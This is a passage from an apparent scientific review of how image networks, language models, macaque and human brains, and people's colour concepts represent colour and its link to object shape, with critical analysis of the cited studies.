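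Some of this agreement was already in the inputs. The decimal and Gaussian inputs had a correlation of nearly 1 before training, so a correlation above 0.8 afterwards doesn't show that training produced the agreement. The binary inputs are better evidence, because their correlation with the other two was only about 0.6. The list positions had almost no correlation with the other inputs, but they contained information about the colour categories.

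All the networks also learned the same five labels, which could by itself produce high correlations. Here is an invented example with two reds and two greens:

| Pair | Distance in network A | Distance in network B |
|---|---|---|
| The two reds | 1 | 2 |
| The two greens | 2 | 1 |
| Each red and each green (four pairs) | 10 | 10 |

The distances between shades in the two networks correlate at 0.99, because both networks separate reds from greens. But the reds are closer together than the greens in one network and further apart than the greens in the other, and this difference barely lowers the correlation. High correlations among networks trained on the same categories are therefore weak evidence that the networks arrange the individual shades alike.

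Laakso and Cottrell's method answers the objection that two spaces with different numbers of dimensions can't be compared. But it matches the patterns in one network to those in the other by the colour sample that produced them. That is a sensible way to compare networks, but it doesn't test the strong relational claim that distances alone identify red, because the sample is already used to tell which pattern is red.

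### The symmetry problem

Suppose a network arranges twelve hues at equal intervals around a circle. The distance between two hues then depends only on how many steps apart they are, so rotating the circle by one step, with red taking orange's place, leaves every distance the same. The circle has twelve such rotations, counting the one that moves nothing, and twelve reflections. Someone given the table of distances without colour names would therefore have 24 equally good ways to add the names, and could put red in any of the twelve positions.

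Laakso and Cottrell's correlation can't detect such a rotation. If one network represented every hue the way another network represents the opposite hue, the distances between hues in the two networks would still correlate at 1. The philosopher Keith Allen describes the human version of this problem in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*. In a thought experiment that goes back to John Locke, tomatoes look to one person the way grass looks to another, and vice versa, but both people call tomatoes red and grass green.

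If colours are arranged irregularly, their distances from one another can be enough to identify them. Suppose red and orange are 1 apart, orange and green are 2 apart, and red and green are 2.5 apart. Only red has the distances 1 and 2.5, so we can find it in a table of distances even without the colour names. If red and green were 2 apart instead, red and orange would both have the distances 1 and 2, so we couldn't tell which was which, although we could still find green.

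Human colour space is irregular. Flachot and colleagues point out that the Munsell system isn't a perfect cylinder, because paints of some hues and lightnesses can't be very colourful. Colour categories also differ in size, and green covers much more of the space than yellow. Savietto and colleagues' uneven ring of hues suggests that vision-language models have irregularities too. Irregularities help identify a colour only if they are larger than the measurement noise. They can also come from the choice of colours, since a set of twenty greens and two reds would make the greens easy to find in any reasonable representation.

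Taylor and Xu's results raise a further difficulty for defining red by its similarities to other colours in image classifiers. If the arrangement of colours in late layers differs between a cup and a car, red doesn't have exactly the same similarities to other colours in both, so the definition would give the network slightly different reds for different objects.

### Matching people's colours without labels

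Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, tested whether the similarities people see between colours are irregular enough to match one group's colours to another's without labels. They collected similarity ratings online from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people, most of whom probably had trouble distinguishing red from green. The study used 93 colours, which make 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself. Each person rated at most 162 pairs, too few to reconstruct an individual's whole colour space, so the researchers pooled the ratings of 128 people at a time.

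They turned each group's ratings into a table of distances and compared the tables with Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, a method that looks for the matching with the smallest total mismatch:

total mismatch = Σ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D*′ₖₗ)² *Γ*ᵢₖ *Γ*ⱼₗ

Here *D*ᵢⱼ is the distance between colours *i* and *j* in the first group, and *D*′ₖₗ is the distance between colours *k* and *l* in the second. *Γ*ᵢₖ is how strongly the method matches colour *i* with colour *k*. The sum covers every combination of two colours from each group. The search can get stuck on a poor solution, so the researchers ran it 200 times for each pair of groups and kept the result with the smallest mismatch. They used the colour labels only afterwards, to check the matches.

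In the invented example with two reds and two greens, matching reds with reds leaves two distances wrong by 1, while matching network A's reds with network B's greens leaves no mismatch. The method would therefore get every colour wrong, despite a correlation of 0.99.

Kawakita and colleagues repeated each comparison with 20 random selections of people and averaged the results:

| Groups compared | Best match is correct | Correct colour among the five best matches |
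|---|---|---|
| Two groups with typical colour vision | 51% | 94% |
| Two colour-blind groups | 57% | 95% |
| One group of each | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 5.4% |

The results within each type of group are good evidence for the strong form of the relational claim, at least for pooled ratings of these 93 colours. The correct colour was nearly always among the five best matches. This would be unlikely if the arrangement of colours could be rotated or reflected without changing the similarities, because the method would then often have chosen a rotated or reflected version. However, the best match was wrong about half the time, so the ratings locate a shade only roughly.

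The colour spaces of typical and colour-blind groups have much in common, even though they match poorly. The tables for one such pair of groups correlated at 0.66, compared with 0.88 for two typical groups and 0.91 for two colour-blind ones. The main visible difference is that reds and greens lie close together for colour-blind people. Kawakita and colleagues suggest that this local difference prevented a good match despite the similar overall layouts.

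### Why a network can match people on one test and fail another

The same team had applied the method to language models in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024). They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 how similar pairs of colours were, giving each colour as a hex code, which writes its red, green and blue values as text. They also calculated distances between colours from pixel values and from CIELAB, a standard colour space designed so that distances approximate the differences people see. The table compares each set of results with the ratings of people with typical colour vision.

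| Source of distances | Rank correlation with people | Colours matched without labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| Pixel values | 0.60 | 5.4% |

CIELAB's correlation is almost as high as GPT-4's, but CIELAB matches hardly any colours. One reason may be that the correlation uses only the order of the distances, while the matching method uses their size. People rated differences on a scale that stopped at 7, while distances in CIELAB keep growing. If people gave a 7 to many pairs of very different colours, CIELAB could get the order nearly right but the distances wrong.

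GPT-4's 91.4% doesn't show that it resembles people more than people resemble each other, because the human data in the two studies differed in quality. The 2024 study pooled all 426 people with typical colour vision, which gives up to about 16 ratings for each pair of colours. The groups of 128 in the 2025 study had at most about five ratings per pair, so their tables were noisier. The GPT results also come from the models' answers and don't show how either model represents colour internally. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) examined the internal representations of models trained only on text and found parts of CIELAB's arrangement in them, so a model can learn some of these relations without images.

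In 2025, Wickramanayaka and Oizumi made a similar comparison for image networks, testing the colour representations of 16 networks against human similarity ratings of 93 colours, using both correlation and matching without labels. According to *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, only CLIP models matched the fine structure of the human ratings. But in *Beyond Color Geometry*, which used graded colour names instead of similarity ratings, the reconstruction model MAE came closest to people and CLIP was well behind. How well a network matches human similarity ratings may be partly independent of how well it matches human colour naming.

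*Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* measured similarity more locally, at the scale of the smallest differences that people can see. The shades that people can't distinguish from a given colour form an ellipse around it. The study tested more than 50 networks on 18 reference colours at four levels of colourfulness. For each reference colour, it sampled 250 shades inside the human ellipse and 250 outside, then selected the 250 of these that were closest to the reference colour in the network's representation. The score is the number of shades in both the ellipse and the network's selection, divided by the number in at least one of them.

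The best network scored about 0.22, which the study interprets as weak agreement with people. But choosing 250 of the 500 shades at random would put about 125 in both sets and 375 in at least one, for a score of 0.33. A score of 0.22 means only about 90 shared shades. If that score is correct, even the best network would be worse than chance, because it would treat shades that people can distinguish from the reference colour as closer to it than shades they can't. This is hard to reconcile with the study's maps, in which the networks' regions often point in roughly the same direction as the human ellipses. The method or the scores may therefore differ from the description, so the low scores are poor evidence that networks lack human-like thresholds.

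The ranking of the networks may be more informative. Networks trained without labels generally did best. AIM-v2, which was trained with language, got the top score, but other language-trained models were near the bottom. VGG-16, an old network, performed similarly to much larger and newer transformers. Most networks did particularly badly on blues.

*The "super-importance of hue" in psychophysics, physiology, and AI*, a conference abstract from the Vision Sciences Society, reports a more human-like result. People were better at noticing changes in hue than changes in colourfulness, though for rendered objects this was true only of orangish colours. Thresholds estimated from several networks with linear readouts had a similar pattern. This needn't conflict with the test with ellipses, which measured the similarity between whole sets of activations. A linear readout can pick up differences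 between shades that barely affect that similarity.

A network can also arrange colours correctly overall but have the wrong thresholds. Suppose a person is twice as sensitive to changes in hue as to changes in colourfulness, and the reverse is true of a network. The person's ellipse is then longest in the direction of colourfulness and the network's in the direction of hue, so the two overlap poorly. But both may still place red far from green and close to orange, and their distances between widely separated colours could be highly correlated. Conversely, a network could have accurate thresholds everywhere and still place the wrong one of two very different colours closer to red.

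Results also depend on which alternative explanations a study considers. *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2023) found that a simple algorithm based on wavelets, which analyse a picture at several scales, predicted people's colour judgements better than leading image classifiers did on every set of images tested. This held even when the algorithm used the same red, green and blue values as the classifiers. A classifier that correlates well with people's judgements may therefore still do worse than a method that learns nothing about objects. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn more generally that similar tables of similarities can mislead researchers about how a system works. Two systems may both place red close to orange, for example, when one compares hues and the other has learned that the two colours occur on the same objects.

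### Does the same structure mean the same experience?

Kawakita and colleagues conjecture that people whose colour similarity structures don't match must have different experiences, but they don't claim that people whose structures match have the same ones. Allen criticises news coverage that presented the work as the strongest evidence yet that people share the same experiences of colour. He says the researchers' hypothesis is that the same structure means identical experiences, which is a stronger claim than their paper makes.

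Allen, like Kawakita and colleagues, uses language models as a counterexample to the stronger claim. GPT-4's answers match human colour similarities very well, but this alone is no reason to think that it experiences red. A defender of the stronger claim could reply that it concerns the structure of experiences, and that GPT-4's answers reveal only a structure of judgements. But the same applies to people's answers, because the study measured their judgements too. Kawakita and colleagues acknowledge that similarity ratings may partly reflect concepts and not just how colours look. Two people might therefore give similar ratings because they learned the same colour words.

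Pooling the ratings could also hide a few people in each group who had unusual colour experiences. Zimnicki and Rogers found that individuals differ reliably. They asked people to compare 58 colours in groups of three, and built a separate three-dimensional colour space for each person. A person's own space predicted their remaining judgements better than other people's spaces did. These differences may be too small to prevent a match between two individuals, but this can't be tested with pooled data. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that a reliable test would take more than 4,000 ratings from each person, and a University of Tokyo press release describes individual comparisons as a follow-up.

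The comparison with colour-blind people also raises the problem of holism again. As the introduction to Allen's article notes, one difference changes relationships throughout a structure. If reds and greens lie closer together for a colour-blind person, blue can't keep all its usual distances to both, even if that person distinguishes blue from yellow normally. On a strict relational definition, their blue would then be a different colour from other people's. Laakso and Cottrell's approach allows a more moderate answer, because positions can be more or less similar. The colour-blind person's red would differ greatly from other people's, and their blue perhaps only slightly.

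## Does the primate brain combine colour with shape?

Researchers often compare image classifiers with the ventral visual pathway, a chain of brain areas that primates use to recognise objects. It starts in V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual signals, continues through V2, V3 and V4, and ends in the inferotemporal cortex. In classifiers, the representation of colour depends more on the object in later layers than in earlier ones. Evidence on whether the same happens along the pathway in monkeys and people is mixed, partly because recordings from single neurons can detect things that brain scans miss.

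### Neurons in the colour patches

The inferotemporal cortex of macaques contains several small regions, called colour patches, that respond more to coloured stripes than to black-and-white ones. In *The representation of colored objects in macaque color patches*, Chang, Bao and Tsao (2017) recorded single neurons in a middle patch and in two anterior patches, which lie further along the visual pathway. The monkeys looked at 82 pictures from ten categories, including human faces, monkey faces and geometric patterns. Each picture came in eight hues, and each pixel had the same luminance across all eight.

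Hue affected the responses of 75% of neurons in the middle patch and 85% and 89% in the anterior ones, compared with 27% of a small sample from other parts of the inferotemporal cortex. The researchers correlated each neuron's responses to the eight hues in one category of object with its responses to the same hues in another. They also tested whether hue interacted with shape, by which they meant everything about an object except its hue. The results of these analyses for the patches cover only the neurons that responded to hue.

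| Region | Average correlation of hue responses between categories | Neurons with an interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Middle patch | 0.533 | 41 of 65 (63%) |
| Anterior lateral patch | 0.686 | 40 of 55 (73%) |
| Anterior medial patch | 0.706 | 47 of 80 (59%) |
| Outside the patches | 0.119 | 0 of 33 |

The last row includes many neurons that hardly responded to hue. A neuron that doesn't respond to hue can't show an interaction between hue and shape, so the zero doesn't mean that these neurons combined the two independently.

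### Keeping the same preference at different strengths

A neuron can prefer the same hues in every object and still show an interaction, if the object changes how strongly it responds. Here is an invented neuron that multiplies a number for the hue by a number for the object:

| Hue | Spikes for an apple | Spikes for a car |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 20 | 10 |
| Yellow | 12 | 6 |
| Green | 4 | 2 |

The two columns correlate at 1, because the neuron responds more to red than to yellow, and more to yellow than to green, for both objects. But changing green to red adds 16 spikes for the apple and only 8 for the car. If the neuron simply added a response to hue and a response to shape, the change would be the same for both.

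Chang and colleagues found signs of multiplication in the real neurons. For each neuron, they compared the spread of its responses to the 82 objects in its best hue with the spread in its worst hue. If the neurons simply added hue to shape, the two spreads would be the same, but the spread was smaller in the worst hue. Likewise, the invented neuron's responses to the apple and the car differ by 10 spikes in red but only 2 in green. Noise could explain part of the difference in the real neurons, since neurons usually become more variable when they fire more, but it is unlikely to explain interactions in so many neurons.

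Multiplication doesn't fully explain the responses, because the measured correlations were well below 1. Noise also lowers the correlations, so we can't tell from them how much a neuron's hue preference changed from one category to another. Still, preferences rarely disappeared or reversed. In all but one of the 200 neurons, hue responses for the 27 objects where the neuron distinguished hues worst correlated positively with those for the 27 objects where it distinguished them best.

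Chang and colleagues tested whether hue could be read in the same way from every object by training linear readouts to identify the hue of all 82 objects. With 50 neurons, the readouts performed better in both anterior patches than in the middle one. Readouts trained to identify the object regardless of hue performed better in the middle patch. The researchers conclude that the brain gradually separates hue from shape along these patches.

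The readouts were tested on different presentations of the same objects used in training, so they never had to identify the hue of a new object. However, a readout with 50 weights for each hue can't learn a separate rule for each of 82 objects, so its success depends on something the objects share, even though most neurons also show an interaction.

The anterior medial patch favours some hues over others. Only 9% of its neurons preferred one of the four hues from purple to green, compared with 47% in the anterior lateral patch, and its responses to grey were close to those for cyan and green. It also distinguished individual monkeys better than most other kinds of object. Chang and colleagues suggest that it may help to process the colours of faces and bodies, although its neurons preferred red and yellow even in grapes and abstract shapes.

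In *Gamma oscillations provide a stable geometric scaffold for color representation*, Li, Hasegawa and Tanigawa (2026) placed 128 electrodes on the surface of the temporal cortex in each of two macaques. They measured gamma activity, electrical rhythms of roughly 40 to 80 cycles a second, while the monkeys looked at bars, crosses and triangles in red, green and blue. The activity patterns for the nine pictures clustered by colour. A steady colour signal accounted for about 45% of the variation between pictures, a colour signal that changed over time for about 50%, and shape for less than 5%.

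These results fit a colour code that works across shapes, but a surface electrode picks up activity from many neurons at once. If neighbouring neurons prefer different shapes, their preferences can cancel out in the combined signal. The three shapes were also much simpler than the objects Chang and colleagues used. One of the two monkeys had a clear shape signal, although it accounted for a small share of the variation.

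### Why earlier recordings found fewer interactions

Earlier recordings had suggested that most neurons in the inferotemporal cortex add colour and shape signals together. In *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Object Selectivity in Macaque Inferotemporal Cortex*, McMahon (2005) showed two monkeys two shapes, each in red and in green. Of 116 neurons that responded to the pictures, 53% distinguished the shapes, 50% distinguished the colours and 24% distinguished both. Only 16 neurons (14%) showed an interaction, meaning that the effect of colour depended on the shape, and this interaction was usually weaker than the separate effects of colour and shape. McMahon and Olson (2009) argue in the published version, *Linearly additive shape and color signals in monkey inferotemporal cortex*, that the brain can represent combinations of shape and colour without neurons that specialise in them.

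The number of pictures explains part of the difference. A neuron that multiplies responds to a red square, a green square, a red circle and a green circle with an interaction equal to

(red − green) × (square − circle)

where each word stands for the neuron's number for that hue or shape. This is zero unless the neuron distinguishes both the colours and the shapes. Since only 24% of McMahon's neurons clearly did, a test with two shapes and two colours could not have found many interactions of this kind, even if every neuron multiplied. With 82 objects and eight hues, nearly every neuron that responds to colour will also distinguish some of the objects.

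Chang and colleagues also recorded each neuron's responses to far more pictures, about 4,600 to 6,600 compared with McMahon's minimum of 64, so they could detect much smaller interactions. They recorded from colour patches, which McMahon did not target. The percentages count neurons with a detectable interaction and don't measure how large it is. The two studies therefore agree more closely than the figures of 14% and 63% suggest. Colour and shape can also each have a large separate effect on a neuron that shows an interaction.

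If neurons combined colour and shape to recognise particular objects, we might expect face neurons to be especially good at distinguishing the colours that faces have. Duyck, Chang and colleagues tested this in *Color Tuning of Face-Selective Neurons in Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex* (2021), using 173 neurons that responded at least twice as strongly to faces as to bodies and fruit. They coloured the pictures in 16 hues without changing how light or dark each part was. Many of the neurons preferred warm colours, but so did nearby neurons that weren't selective for faces.

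The face neurons as a group were also poor at distinguishing between the most common face colours. A neuron can prefer these colours and still distinguish them poorly, because its response changes little around its preferred hue and is most informative where it rises or falls steeply. Duyck and colleagues think that face neurons may help to judge how reddish a face is, but that other circuits handle most of the colour differences between objects. Their analysis pooled the responses to different faces, so it doesn't show whether a neuron's hue preference changes from one face to another.

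### Coloured spirals in the human brain

In *Representation of color, form, and their conjunction*, Taylor and Xu (2022) used functional brain scans to study colour and form in people. These scans measured the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity, in cubes of brain 2 mm wide called voxels. In the first experiment, 12 people looked at red or green spirals that turned clockwise or anticlockwise. In the second, 13 people, four of whom had been in the first, looked at red or green patterns made of curved or spiky shapes.

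Linear readouts could identify both colour and form in every region Taylor and Xu examined except a central colour region, where they could identify only colour. To test whether the two features were independent, Taylor and Xu trained a readout to distinguish red from green in clockwise spirals and tested it on anticlockwise ones. They did the same for form, training on one colour and testing on the other. In every region where a readout could identify a feature, it could still do so when the other feature changed.

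But a readout can succeed in this test even if colour and shape interact slightly. Taylor and Xu therefore also used pairs of stimuli, following an earlier study. In some 12-second blocks, a red clockwise spiral alternated every second with a green anticlockwise one. In other blocks, the colours were swapped. The blood signal is too slow to separate the two spirals, so the scan records something close to their sum.

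This experiment tests whether the brain binds colour to orientation. If colour and orientation have independent effects, both kinds of block produce the same total response, so a readout can distinguish the two only if the response depends on which colour goes with which orientation. The researchers also switched the coloured and black parts of each spiral during the block, so every point on the screen was red, green and black equally often in both conditions.

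Readouts could distinguish the paired blocks in V1, V2 and V3, though some results only approached statistical significance. A third test, of whether the change from red to green produced a different pattern in each kind of spiral, gave similar evidence in V1 and V2. None of the tests gave consistent evidence of an interaction in the higher regions, or between colour and curvature in any region. Taylor and Xu conclude that the human visual pathway represents colour and form largely independently, with a small interaction for simple forms in early areas.

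The V4 result is weaker than in the earlier study, which had found an interaction there too. In macaques, *Integration of color, orientation, and size functional domains in the ventral pathway* (2017) found that cortical areas selective for colour and for orientation overlap only partly in V2 but extensively in V4. A scan can therefore show little interaction between two features even where the areas selective for them overlap.

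### What brain scans can miss

Each voxel contains many neurons, and averaging them can make interactive coding look independent. Suppose half the neurons in a voxel respond only to red clockwise spirals and the other half only to red anticlockwise ones. The voxel as a whole responds to red regardless of orientation. If another voxel contains neurons for red clockwise and green clockwise spirals, it seems to respond to orientation alone. Every neuron in this example responds to one combination, but the scan would suggest separate codes for colour and orientation.

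Taylor and Xu acknowledge that scans could miss neurons of this kind, but point out that such neurons would have to be arranged differently in the higher regions, where the scans detected single features but not combinations. This makes the explanation less simple. The macaque recordings are still a good reason to take it seriously, because most hue-tuned neurons in the colour patches showed an interaction.

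The analysis may also have removed some interactions, because the researchers rescaled every pattern of activity to the same mean and spread. This would erase any interaction that only made a whole pattern stronger or weaker. *The physiology and psychophysics of the color-form relationship*, a 2015 review, cautions that when a readout succeeds on brain scans, it isn't always clear what information it uses.

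### Colour and shape in working memory

In a later scanning study, colour began to affect the representation of shape once people had to remember an object. *Interactive shape and color representation in visual working memory for colored objects* (Xu, Swinchoski and colleagues, 2025) reports showing 12 people bicycles and couches in shades of red and green. After a blank delay of about 11 seconds, they said whether a new picture matched in both shape and shade. While people were looking at the objects, a readout trained to distinguish red bicycles from red couches worked just as well on green ones. During the delay, it worked less well on the other colour than on the one it was trained on, in regions that respond strongly to shape and in those that respond strongly to colour.

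Xu and colleagues suggest that the brain partly merges colour and shape to store them more efficiently. Alternatively, people may have remembered red and green objects differently because green was harder. They noticed 81% of changes in the shade of red but only 58% of changes in the shade of green. This difference in difficulty could have altered brain activity during the delay even if the brain did not merge the two features.

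The lack of an interaction during viewing is also weaker evidence than it seems, because readouts could barely distinguish red from green objects in these scans. A colour signal that weak might not measurably change the shape patterns. This doesn't undermine the positive result from the delay, when the shape patterns did change, which shows that the scans detected some difference between red and green trials.

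### Do brains and classifiers change in opposite directions?

Hue becomes easier to decode regardless of the object along the macaque colour patches, whereas the colour spaces of different objects become less alike with depth in the classifiers. Xu and colleagues found no interaction between colour and shape in the higher regions of the human brain during viewing, so they see a discrepancy between networks and the human brain. The difference may be real, but existing studies can't establish it because they sampled different things and measured them differently.

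Chang and colleagues chose regions that respond strongly to colour and kept only the neurons that distinguished hues, whereas the classifier study used all the units in a layer, including those that mainly represent shape. Outside the colour patches, the macaque recordings looked more like a late classifier layer, because hue preferences agreed poorly across categories and the neurons' responses grouped pictures of faces by identity rather than hue. A fairer comparison would use only the colour-selective units in each layer and test whether their hue preferences agree across objects.

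The recordings also begin at a stage closer to a classifier's middle layers than to its first, because the middle patch is already well along the visual pathway. They therefore can't show whether hue was easier or harder to separate from shape in V1.

The measures can disagree even for the same neurons. Suppose two neurons each multiply a hue value by an object value. The first neuron's hue value is 1 for red and orange and 0 for green, and the second's is 1 for red and 0 for orange and green. A cup triples the first neuron's response and leaves the second's unchanged, while a car does the reverse.

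| Colour | Cup | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Orange | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Green | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Each neuron has the same hue preference in both objects, and a readout that uses only the second neuron detects red in both. But orange is 1 away from red and 3 away from green in the cup, and these distances are reversed in the car. The two colour spaces correlate at −0.38. This would count as a shared hue code in the study of the colour patches and as interactive coding in the study of the classifiers.

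The human scans can't answer the question either, because they used only red and green. Two colours give only one distance, so researchers can't compare how colours are arranged for different objects. Scanning people while they look at several objects, each in six or more hues, would allow the same comparison as in the classifiers, though weak colour signals from real objects would make it difficult.

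Training could explain any real difference between monkeys and object classifiers, as it might for vision-language models. Unlike an object classifier, a monkey has to judge whether a fruit is ripe or a face is flushed. If so, networks trained to report colours as well as object names should develop a more consistent hue code in some of their late units. The monkeys in the recordings were only looking at a fixed point, so any benefit that led to such a code would have to come from their earlier experience or from evolution.

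### Grey strawberries

Macaque brains also link objects to their usual colours. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain*, scanned three monkeys that had eaten strawberries, watermelon, cabbage, kiwi, bananas and corn. They trained a readout to distinguish red, green and yellow stripes from the activity in each colour patch, then tested it on activity from grey pictures of the food. In six of seven patches, it picked the food's usual colour more often than chance. In those patches, then, a grey strawberry and red stripes produced partly similar activity.

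This is a stricter test than training a readout on grey pictures, as Chen and colleagues did with vision transformers, because this readout could not learn which shapes go with which colours. Zhao and colleagues also ran a test without bananas and corn, whose long shapes made them easy to recognise. A readout trained on one red and one green food could still sort the other two in three patches. But the study used only six foods, and its statistics relied on repeated scans of them, so a few accidental similarities between foods and colours could have a large effect.

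The researchers then showed strawberries, watermelon, cabbage and kiwi in their usual colours and with red and green swapped. The two sets contained the same shapes and the same colours, so any difference in response must come from the combinations. Activity patterns differed in two patches, one near the back of the inferotemporal cortex and one slightly further forward. The scans therefore detected an interaction between colour and shape for familiar objects, whereas Taylor and Xu used unfamiliar spirals.

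Experience can increase the number of neurons that respond to combinations. McMahon describes an experiment in which researchers trained monkeys to respond to particular combinations of shape parts. Neurons that responded to a combination made up 18% of the sample for trained objects and 9% for untrained ones. Interactive coding of colour and shape could similarly be strongest for combinations that an animal has learned.

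In *The representation of object concepts across the brain*, Loggia, Feibes and colleagues (2025) controlled that learning much more closely. Two macaques spent years matching invented shapes to colours on a touchscreen at home. In the scanner, they saw either a colourless shape or a shapeless patch of colour, and had to keep the missing feature in mind until they could choose it. A readout trained on the colour patches and tested on the shapes, or the reverse, worked mainly in the front of the temporal lobe and in parts of the frontal cortex, and hardly worked in V1 to V4.

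This partly conflicts with the study of fruit, in which readouts also transferred from colours to grey objects in V4 and the posterior colour patches. The monkeys in that study knew the objects from eating them, and no task required them to remember a colour, so the two studies may have measured different kinds of association. The studies agree more closely about objects shown in the wrong colour. Loggia and colleagues found stronger responses to mismatched pairs of colour and shape than to learned ones in V2, V3, V4 and the inferotemporal cortex. The differences were largest near the back of the inferotemporal cortex, close to where Zhao and colleagues found theirs.

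At the front of the temporal lobe, responses to the colourless shapes also partly reflected the structure of colour space. Shapes that the monkeys had learned to pair with similar colours produced similar patterns of activity. The shapes themselves had no such order, so the similarity in activity probably came from the learned colours. The comparison used only six hues and two animals, but it suggests that the brain can store an object's colour partly by its relations to other colours.

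## Do people's colour concepts change with the object?

Like the macaques, people learn which colours go with which objects. Whether this changes their concept of red depends on what counts as a change. The meaning of the word "red" varies with the object, since it covers different shades in "red hair" and "red wine". The border between categories may also shift, so that people call the same hue yellow on a banana and orange on a carrot. The object may also affect how a colour looks, so that a grey banana appears slightly yellow. Evidence for one of these effects isn't evidence for the others.

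### White hair and white clouds

In *A Context-Sensitive Representation of Word Meanings* (1976), Halff, Ortony and Anderson asked people to compare the redness of objects described as red in sentences. The answers suggested that people have a different range of shades in mind for each object, rather than one standard red. But people can use the word this way without seeing colours differently. Someone who calls a friend's hair red can still match it to a copper-coloured paint sample that they wouldn't call red.

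The object can also change which colours people consider similar. Medin and Shoben (1988), in *Context and Structure in Conceptual Combination*, gave 46 students sets of three phrases, such as "white hair", "grey hair" and "black hair", and asked which two were most alike. Each student saw a set of adjectives with only one of three nouns. The published proportions imply groups of 14, 17 and 15 students:

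| Noun | Chose white and grey | Chose grey and black |
|---|---|---|
| Clouds | 6 of 14 (43%) | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| Bears | 4 of 17 (23%) | 13 of 17 (77%) |
| Hair | 11 of 15 (73%) | 4 of 15 (27%) |

Medin and Shoben emphasise the reversal between hair and clouds, but the students split 8 to 6, which is close to even. The difference between hair and bears is much more convincing, and so is the result for black, blue and green. For shoes, 15 of 17 students chose black and blue, while for eyes, 13 of 15 chose blue and green. Across all 16 sets of adjectives, which also included materials and ways of cooking, the choices varied with the noun more than chance would explain.

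These results resemble Taylor and Xu's finding that an object classifier arranges colours differently for different objects. But the students compared phrases and saw no colours. Medin and Shoben explain the answers for hair and clouds by people's knowledge of causes. Hair turns grey and white with age, while grey and black clouds both bring storms. Someone can know this and still see the same difference between white and grey in hair as in clouds. The answers for eyes may have a simpler explanation, which is that "blue" and "green" stand for more similar shades in eyes than in shoes.

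The study tested a theory that resembles independent coding. In Smith and Osherson's modification model, a concept is a list of properties with votes for each possible value. "Apple" might have 25 votes for red and 5 for green. Adding the word "red" moves all 30 votes to red and gives colour more weight, but doesn't change shape or texture. Medin and Shoben found that properties aren't this separate. People rated metal spoons as more typical than wooden ones, but rated wooden spoons as more typical of large spoons. They suspect colour works the same way, since a brown apple is probably less shiny than a red one and more likely to contain a worm.

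Colour is also more important to some concepts than to others. In another of their experiments, nearly everyone judged that yellow cherries and yellow blood practically never occur. Yet yellow cherries averaged 4.29 and yellow blood 1.86 on a scale from 0 to 10 for how far each would still count as a cherry or as blood. A classifier could produce this result with a single yellow feature by giving it a larger negative weight for "blood" than for "cherry".

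### The border between yellow and orange

Mitterer and de Ruiter (2008), in *Recalibrating Color Categories Using World Knowledge*, showed 12 Dutch speakers drawings of a banana, a carrot and a sock in seven hues from orange to yellow, and asked them to classify each drawing as orange or yellow. They chose yellow more often for the banana than for the sock, and less often for the carrot. According to the statistical model, a hue that people called yellow 50% of the time on the sock would be called yellow about 71% of the time on the banana and 39% on the carrot.

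A border can move in this way even if colour and object are completely independent. With independent coding, the score of a linear readout for yellow is

score = *w* · *a*(*o*) + *w* · *b*(*c*) + bias

where *a*(*o*) is the object's part of the representation, *b*(*c*) is the colour's part and *w* is the list of readout weights. If the banana's part adds to the score, the readout will accept a more orange hue as yellow on a banana, although each hue contributes the same amount to every object. The statistical model behind the percentages above assumes just such a fixed contribution from the object.

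This may also explain why the object mattered most for hues in the middle of the range. If people already call a hue yellow 95% of the time on a sock, the same fixed contribution would only raise this to 98% on a banana. Mitterer and de Ruiter instead suggest that knowledge has less influence on how people see hues close to typical yellow.

In the main experiment, 52 other people first memorised drawings of objects with typical colours. Half saw yellow objects, such as lemons and bananas, in an ambiguous yellow-orange, and orange objects in a clear orange. The other half saw the yellow objects in a clear yellow and the orange ones in the ambiguous hue. Then everyone judged the colour of a sock, supposedly to fill time before a memory test. People who had seen the ambiguous hue on yellow objects were more likely to call the sock yellow when it was shown in the middle hues.

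The two groups had also seen different ranges of hues, which could by itself have affected their judgements. Mitterer and de Ruiter showed the same hues to another 52 people on objects without a typical colour, such as a crayon in place of the banana. This time the groups judged the sock alike, so knowledge of the objects must have caused the original difference.

The experiment shows that when people learn a border between yellow and orange from bananas and lemons, they also apply it to socks. If people had a separate yellow for each object, we would expect the opposite. However, they may have learned only how to use the word "yellow" during the experiment. Mitterer and de Ruiter reply that the effect faded during the test, whereas a new rule for using the word should have lasted. This reply isn't very strong, because people also saw the sock in clearer yellows and oranges, which could have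 led them to revise such a rule.

Naming habits influence how people classify an object's colour. Dutch speakers call the middle traffic light orange, while German speakers call it yellow. Mitterer, Horschig and colleagues found that Dutch speakers classed the hue on a picture of a traffic light as orange more often than German speakers did, although real traffic lights have the same colour in both countries.

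### Does a grey banana look yellow?

Knowing an object's usual colour could help people allow for the lighting. The light that reaches the eye depends on both the surface and the lamp. Under a lamp that gives off red, green and blue light in the proportions 1, 0.7 and 0.7, a white sheet that reflects all light equally sends the eye the same light as a pink sheet under a white lamp. People still usually see white paper as white, an ability that psychologists call colour constancy. Because bananas are usually yellow, a banana in the same room that also looks reddish is a clue that the tint comes from the lamp.

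Hansen, Olkkonen and colleagues (2006), in *Memory modulates color appearance*, tested whether knowing an object's usual colour changes how its colour looks. They showed 14 people photographs of fruit on a grey background and asked them to adjust each fruit's colour until it looked grey. People made the banana slightly blue, the opposite of yellow, which suggests that a truly grey banana still looked yellowish to them. Their settings for plain discs and patches of random noise didn't differ significantly from grey.

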